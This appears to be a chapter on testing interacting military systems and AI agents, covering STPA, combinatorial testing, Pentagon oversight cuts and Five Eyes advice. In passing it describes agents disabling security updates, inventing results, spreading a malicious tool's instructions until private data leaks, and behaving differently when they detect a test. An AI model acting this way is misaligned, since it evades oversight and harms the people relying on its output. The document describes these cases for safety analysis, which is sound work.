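Engineers usually test a system against its own specification, which lists the inputs to expect and the results to produce. In the earlier example of the launcher that vanishes from the map, one team could test the filter, another could test the program that removes old targets, and both components would pass. The fault appears only when the two run together, and neither team has a reason to test them that way.

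When testing one system, testers also tend to replace its neighbours with simulators. They build each simulator from what they believe about the neighbour, so it will repeat any mistake in their understanding. Four other methods can find some of the faults that these tests miss.

### Certifying an exchange of data

The simplest method is to certify that two systems exchange data correctly. A tester sends known messages from one system and checks what arrives in the other. The Pentagon's Joint Interoperability Test Command does much of this testing for American forces. Before the Project Convergence exercises, such a test could have shown that a satellite terminal and the artillery software used grid references of different lengths.

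But data can arrive intact and still mislead someone. In the earlier example of the closed airfield, the word "closed" reaches the rescue software correctly, so the exchange would pass the test even though the two offices understand the word differently. To catch the fault, the tester would have to ask both offices what they would do after reading the entry.

A certificate also covers only the versions the tester compared. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic tests of major American military systems. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a test of the system that distributes encryption keys. Sending keys over the network worked until an upgrade broke the connections.

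If a language model translates messages between systems, one correct exchange proves little because the next may come out differently, so testers have to estimate an error rate. A model that translates 300 test messages without a mistake could still have a true error rate of 1%, since a model with that rate would make no mistakes in 300 messages about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 messages without a mistake. The result applies only to that version of the model and to messages like those in the test.

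### Testing a whole mission

An end-to-end test follows one job through every system and person involved, for example from the first sighting of a launcher to the damage report. Because real users are trying to finish real work, the test can expose faults that nobody thought to look for.

The Pentagon is developing separate medical applications for recording care at the point of injury, at small clinics and at field hospitals. DOT&E reports that when medical staff used them to treat simulated patients, records did not consistently transfer from one application to the next. A doctor might therefore not know which drugs a medic had already given. Testing each application separately could easily have missed the transfer problem.

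Another of the programme's applications shows commanders the state of medical units and supplies. It displayed data from outside sources inaccurately, so users had to open other systems to get the right figures. DOT&E judged it not operationally effective, and its developers have since made several improvements.

End-to-end tests are expensive, so testers run few of them and miss rare faults. If an interaction spoils one mission in 100 at random, it has an 87% chance of occurring at least once in 200 test missions. If it spoils one in 1,000, the chance is only 18%. Repeating the same mission under the same conditions may never reveal a fault that occurs only in different weather, with a different software version or with a tired operator.

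A test environment can also differ from the systems in use. The Global Command and Control System – Joint, an older system that combines sensor and intelligence data into a common map, has a test environment with both simulated and live connections. However, it doesn't reproduce how each combatant command has configured the software, and each site decides when to upgrade. Testers therefore plan to run more tests at individual sites after each release. These will find faults under more realistic conditions, but later.

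DOT&E says test ranges for long-range strikes still need realistic command networks that connect sensors to weapons across different services and classification levels. Some combined systems have not been tested as a whole. US Cyber Command's Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture combines several programmes for planning and carrying out cyber operations. Nobody ran an operational test of the combined architecture in the 2025 fiscal year, and the services kept fielding parts of it with testing that DOT&E considers insufficient.

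### Covering combinations with few tests

In combinatorial testing, testers list settings that might affect one another, then look for the fewest tests that cover combinations of their values. For example, three settings with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values for any two settings.

| Test | Satellite link | Date on the report | Target |
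|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working | Present | Stationary |
| 2 | Working | Missing | Moving |
| 3 | Down | Present | Moving |
| 4 | Down | Missing | Stationary |

If the software fails whenever the link is down and the date is missing, test 4 will show it. If it fails only when the link is down, the date is missing and the target is moving, all four tests will pass.

Ten on-off settings have 1,024 combinations (2^10), which would take 43 days to test at an hour each. Testing every combination of values for every group of three settings takes only 13 well-chosen tests, or 13 hours. There are 120 such groups with eight combinations each, for a total of 960, and every test covers 120 of these at once. The approach is worthwhile because most software faults appear with just one or two particular settings, and few need more than three.

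This also improves on the earlier estimate that testing every triple of Maven's 179 data sources would take 107 years, which assumed one triple per test. If each source is either working or not, there are about 7.5 million three-way combinations, and a random test has a one-in-eight chance of covering any one of them. After 119 random tests, the average number left uncovered falls below one, so some set of 119 tests must cover them all. Running that set would take five days. About half the sources would be switched off in each test, so one failure could hide another. A source can also send wrong data, which is harder to represent with an on-off switch.

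Language models undermine the method because nobody can write out the list of settings.

- **Free text.** A ten-word remark drawn from 1,000 common words could take 10^30 forms. Testers can sort remarks into types, such as those that resemble an instruction and those that don't, but two remarks of the same type may affect a model differently.
- **Changing data.** An agent that handled yesterday's records correctly may meet a misleading remark that a clerk typed this morning.
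- **New tools.** An agent with ten tools that makes one to five calls can follow 111,110 different sequences. An eleventh tool raises this to 177,155, before counting the different inputs to each call.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that an agent may also act differently when given the same request twice. Testers would therefore have to repeat each case. Combinatorial testing still works well for the conventional software around a model, such as permissions, connections and program versions. If the permission check holds in 13 tests that cover every three-way combination of ten settings, testers can spend more time on the model.

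### Analysing who controls what

Nancy Leveson, who criticised Perrow for overlooking remedies other than backups, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that begins before any test. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control, whether or not a part has broken. The Australian centre and its partners recommend STPA for AI agents because many of the risks come from interactions between components rather than from isolated flaws.

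Suppose an agent reads incoming reports and can place or lift holds on targets in a database. Analysts would first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a strike on a school or an attack by an enemy launcher that nobody stopped. They would then identify the dangerous states that could lead to those losses, such as a school listed as a valid target.

The analysts would then draw a diagram of who controls what. An officer instructs the agent, the agent changes the database, and planners choose from the targets that are not on hold. The diagram would also include feedback, such as the database confirming each change to the agent and the agent reporting to the officer. For each command in the diagram, the analysts would ask whether it could be unsafe in any of four ways.

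| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it when needed | An analyst notes a new playground, and the agent places no hold |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | The agent holds a real launcher because of a note about a site with a similar name |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent places the hold after the fire order has gone out |
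| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The agent lifts the hold before anyone has looked at a new image |

The last step is to work out how each of these could happen. For example, the hold on targeting a school could end too soon if the agent is allowed to lift a hold once somebody has reviewed the entry, and it uses the date of the last edit to judge whether they have. When a clerk corrects the spelling of the school's name, the date changes and the agent lifts the hold. The school is then a valid target again, even though the clerk, the database and the agent all worked as intended.

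The information the agent gets back can also mislead it. The database may confirm that it saved a hold while planners are still using a list they exported the day before. Neither the agent nor the officer would be alerted that the hold had not reached the planners.

Engineers can turn these findings into rules. The database could store the date of the last review separately from the date of the last edit and let only a named person lift a hold. The software that sends fire orders could check for a hold immediately before sending each order. Testers can then try to break each rule, which is a much smaller job than trying everything an agent might do.

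The amount of work is manageable. If a platform had 40 links that could write data, with three commands each, an analyst would have to give 480 answers to the four questions. At half an hour per answer, that would take 240 hours, or six working weeks. Tracing the causes would take longer, though many links would share causes.

STPA does not estimate how likely an accident is. Its results also depend on how well the analysts know the system, because they won't ask about a link that is missing from their drawing. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, neither company had noticed the internet connection, so it would not have been in the drawing. A good analyst might still have asked what the agent would do under the false assumption that it was isolated.

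Somebody also has to update the drawing whenever an agent gets a new tool. Nobody could do this separately for each of the 103,000 agents that Pentagon staff built in five weeks. A more practical approach would be to analyse a few standard sets of permissions and require every agent to use one of them.

### What the Army tested and what it left for later

The Army has tested NGC2, its shared data system, more often than most programmes test theirs. The 4th Infantry Division held monthly events called Ivy Sting from August 2025 to March 2026. GAO summarises a detailed evaluation by Army testers of one that ran from January to February 2026.

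The results were mostly good. The testers reported progress with AI applications, and the Army integrated data with other services and foreign partners. Its servers handled the software. The radios and satellite links were resilient and effective, but the testers had not tried them at full capacity.

They left several harder questions for later events, including how the data layer and the cloud would work together when communications were poor or cut off. They also wanted to make data translation smoother throughout the system, look for vulnerabilities, and assess how well NGC2 would survive new threats.

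Unplanned interactions are especially likely when communications fail. Suppose a division loses its connection to the cloud for two hours. An officer puts a target on hold in the local copy of the data, while staff elsewhere assign a battery to the same target in the cloud copy. When the connection returns, the software has to reconcile the two changes, and if it keeps the later one, the hold may be lost. This fault might never appear in an exercise with good communications, however many missions the soldiers complete.

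The Army planned a division-level rehearsal for May 2026. It then tested the prototype with subordinate units under combat-like conditions at Project Convergence Capstone 6, between July and September. GAO's August audit gives no results from that event. Those results could help answer the questions left open in February if the Army deliberately cut connections during the event and compared the records afterwards.

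### Who checks Maven and Agent Network?

There is much less public evidence about tests of Maven. DOT&E's report for the 2025 fiscal year has no article on Maven among its department-wide programmes, and none on NGC2 among the Army's. Maven was not yet a formal programme at the time, and it is unclear whether DOT&E now oversees it. DOT&E has published no findings on how well Maven works in combat or how it interacts with other systems. Other military testers may have examined it, but their results could be classified.

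NATO has been somewhat more open about its own version. Rozouvan reports that this version met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, the alliance's military headquarters. That is a useful check, but it doesn't show that anyone looked for interactions the requirements left out.

DOT&E also has far fewer people to do the work. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of the office, saying a review had found redundant and non-essential functions there. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. At the time, the office had 82 civilian and 12 military staff.

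Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Some of the 126 posts were evidently vacant. The number of programmes under oversight also fell, from 265 to 173. If all 30 posts are filled, there are nearly six programmes for each civilian, compared with about three before the cuts. Some of those civilians are administrative staff.

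GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had more programmes to watch, some in fields they didn't know well, and thought this made it more likely that soldiers would receive weapons with undocumented faults. DOT&E did not approve the final plan for the main test of the medical applications or send observers, because it lacked the staff.

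Outsiders may also find it harder to learn what DOT&E discovers. In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They wrote that by 31 July the department had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the DOT&E website. They oppose the cuts, but their staffing figures come from GAO, which said in June that DOT&E was analysing its own workload.

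The Department of War has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout the development and fielding of Agent Network, whose agents present options to commanders. Its announcement contains no test plan, pass mark or results. Testers could replay intelligence from a past operation and count how many important developments the agents missed. They could also plant a false report and see whether an option based on it reached a commander.

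The vague meaning of "agent" makes it harder to decide how much testing a product needs. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* notes that suppliers use the word for anything from a simple script to software that can act across several systems. It recommends classifying each product by its role in the workflow and what it may do without approval. Agents that use tools on critical systems would then be tested in realistic scenarios, against deliberate attacks, and in exercises with the staff who will use them.

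These exercises would also examine how people behave, such as whether a junior officer feels able to question an agent's recommendation. Testing the software alone can't show this, and in Agent Network the commander's judgement is the main safeguard.

### The allied advice and the Pentagon's reply

In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) published joint advice on AI agents. They sort the risks into five classes.

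| Class of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An email assistant can write to anyone's inbox |
| Design and configuration | Software checks a permission once at start-up and keeps relying on the old answer |
| Behaviour | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | One agent makes up a result and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it |

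The agencies describe how a small structural flaw could lead to a cascading failure. The flaw makes a group of agents keep replanning and passing vague tasks to one another. The extra messages overload the system, and parts of it fail. Some agents then invent results, which others trust. One agent picks a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread through the group until the agents reveal private data. No single bug causes the outcome, so testing each agent alone would probably not predict it.

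The agencies also doubt that current tests can give firm assurance. Small changes in wording can alter the results, and agents may behave differently when they detect a test. Until methods improve, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. They also recommend giving agents little access at first, widening it gradually, and putting resilience, containment and the ability to reverse an action ahead of efficiency.

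The American military already goes well beyond this advice, even though one of the agencies that gave it, the National Security Agency, is part of the Pentagon. About a month later, the Pentagon launched Agent Network to support targeting, which is hard to describe as low-risk or non-sensitive work. The programme may follow the agencies' separate advice to require human approval for high-impact actions, because commanders make every decision.

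The advice on reversibility is easier to apply to military systems. If an agent wrongly puts a target on hold, it usually causes a delay, and an officer can lift the hold. Wrongly lifting a hold may cause a strike that nobody can undo, so the agent could have permission to place holds but not to lift them. Even a reversible change can have permanent effects if people act on it before it is reversed, so a wrong hold on a launcher could still lead to deaths. Marking entries made by agents would give planners a reason to check them before relying on them.

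The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, argues that delay is dangerous too. At a conference in September 2026, he called the way the department had always worked "the most risky course of action", Defense One reports. He said that getting permission to test and run software on department networks was a bottleneck, and that the whole process, from inviting proposals to permission to operate, could take 18 months. His office was reviewing each stage and trying out AI to speed up approvals.

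He has a point, since the older systems have also contributed to deaths, as in the Black Hawk shootdown. Suppose planning by hand causes two serious mistakes a month and a new system would cause one. Six months of extra testing would allow six mistakes that the new system would have prevented. But if the new system has a hidden interaction that adds three mistakes a month, fielding it early would raise the total from two a month to four until somebody finds the fault. The argument therefore depends on the error rates of both systems, and the Pentagon has published neither.

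Much of the 18 months may be unrelated to testing. Stanley said that newer contracting methods had cut the time to choose a supplier from months to less than ten days, which reduces delay without dropping any checks. The department could also base the length of testing on what each link can do. A tool that summarises yesterday's cargo flights could be in use within weeks, while testers spend longer on an agent that can change a target's status.
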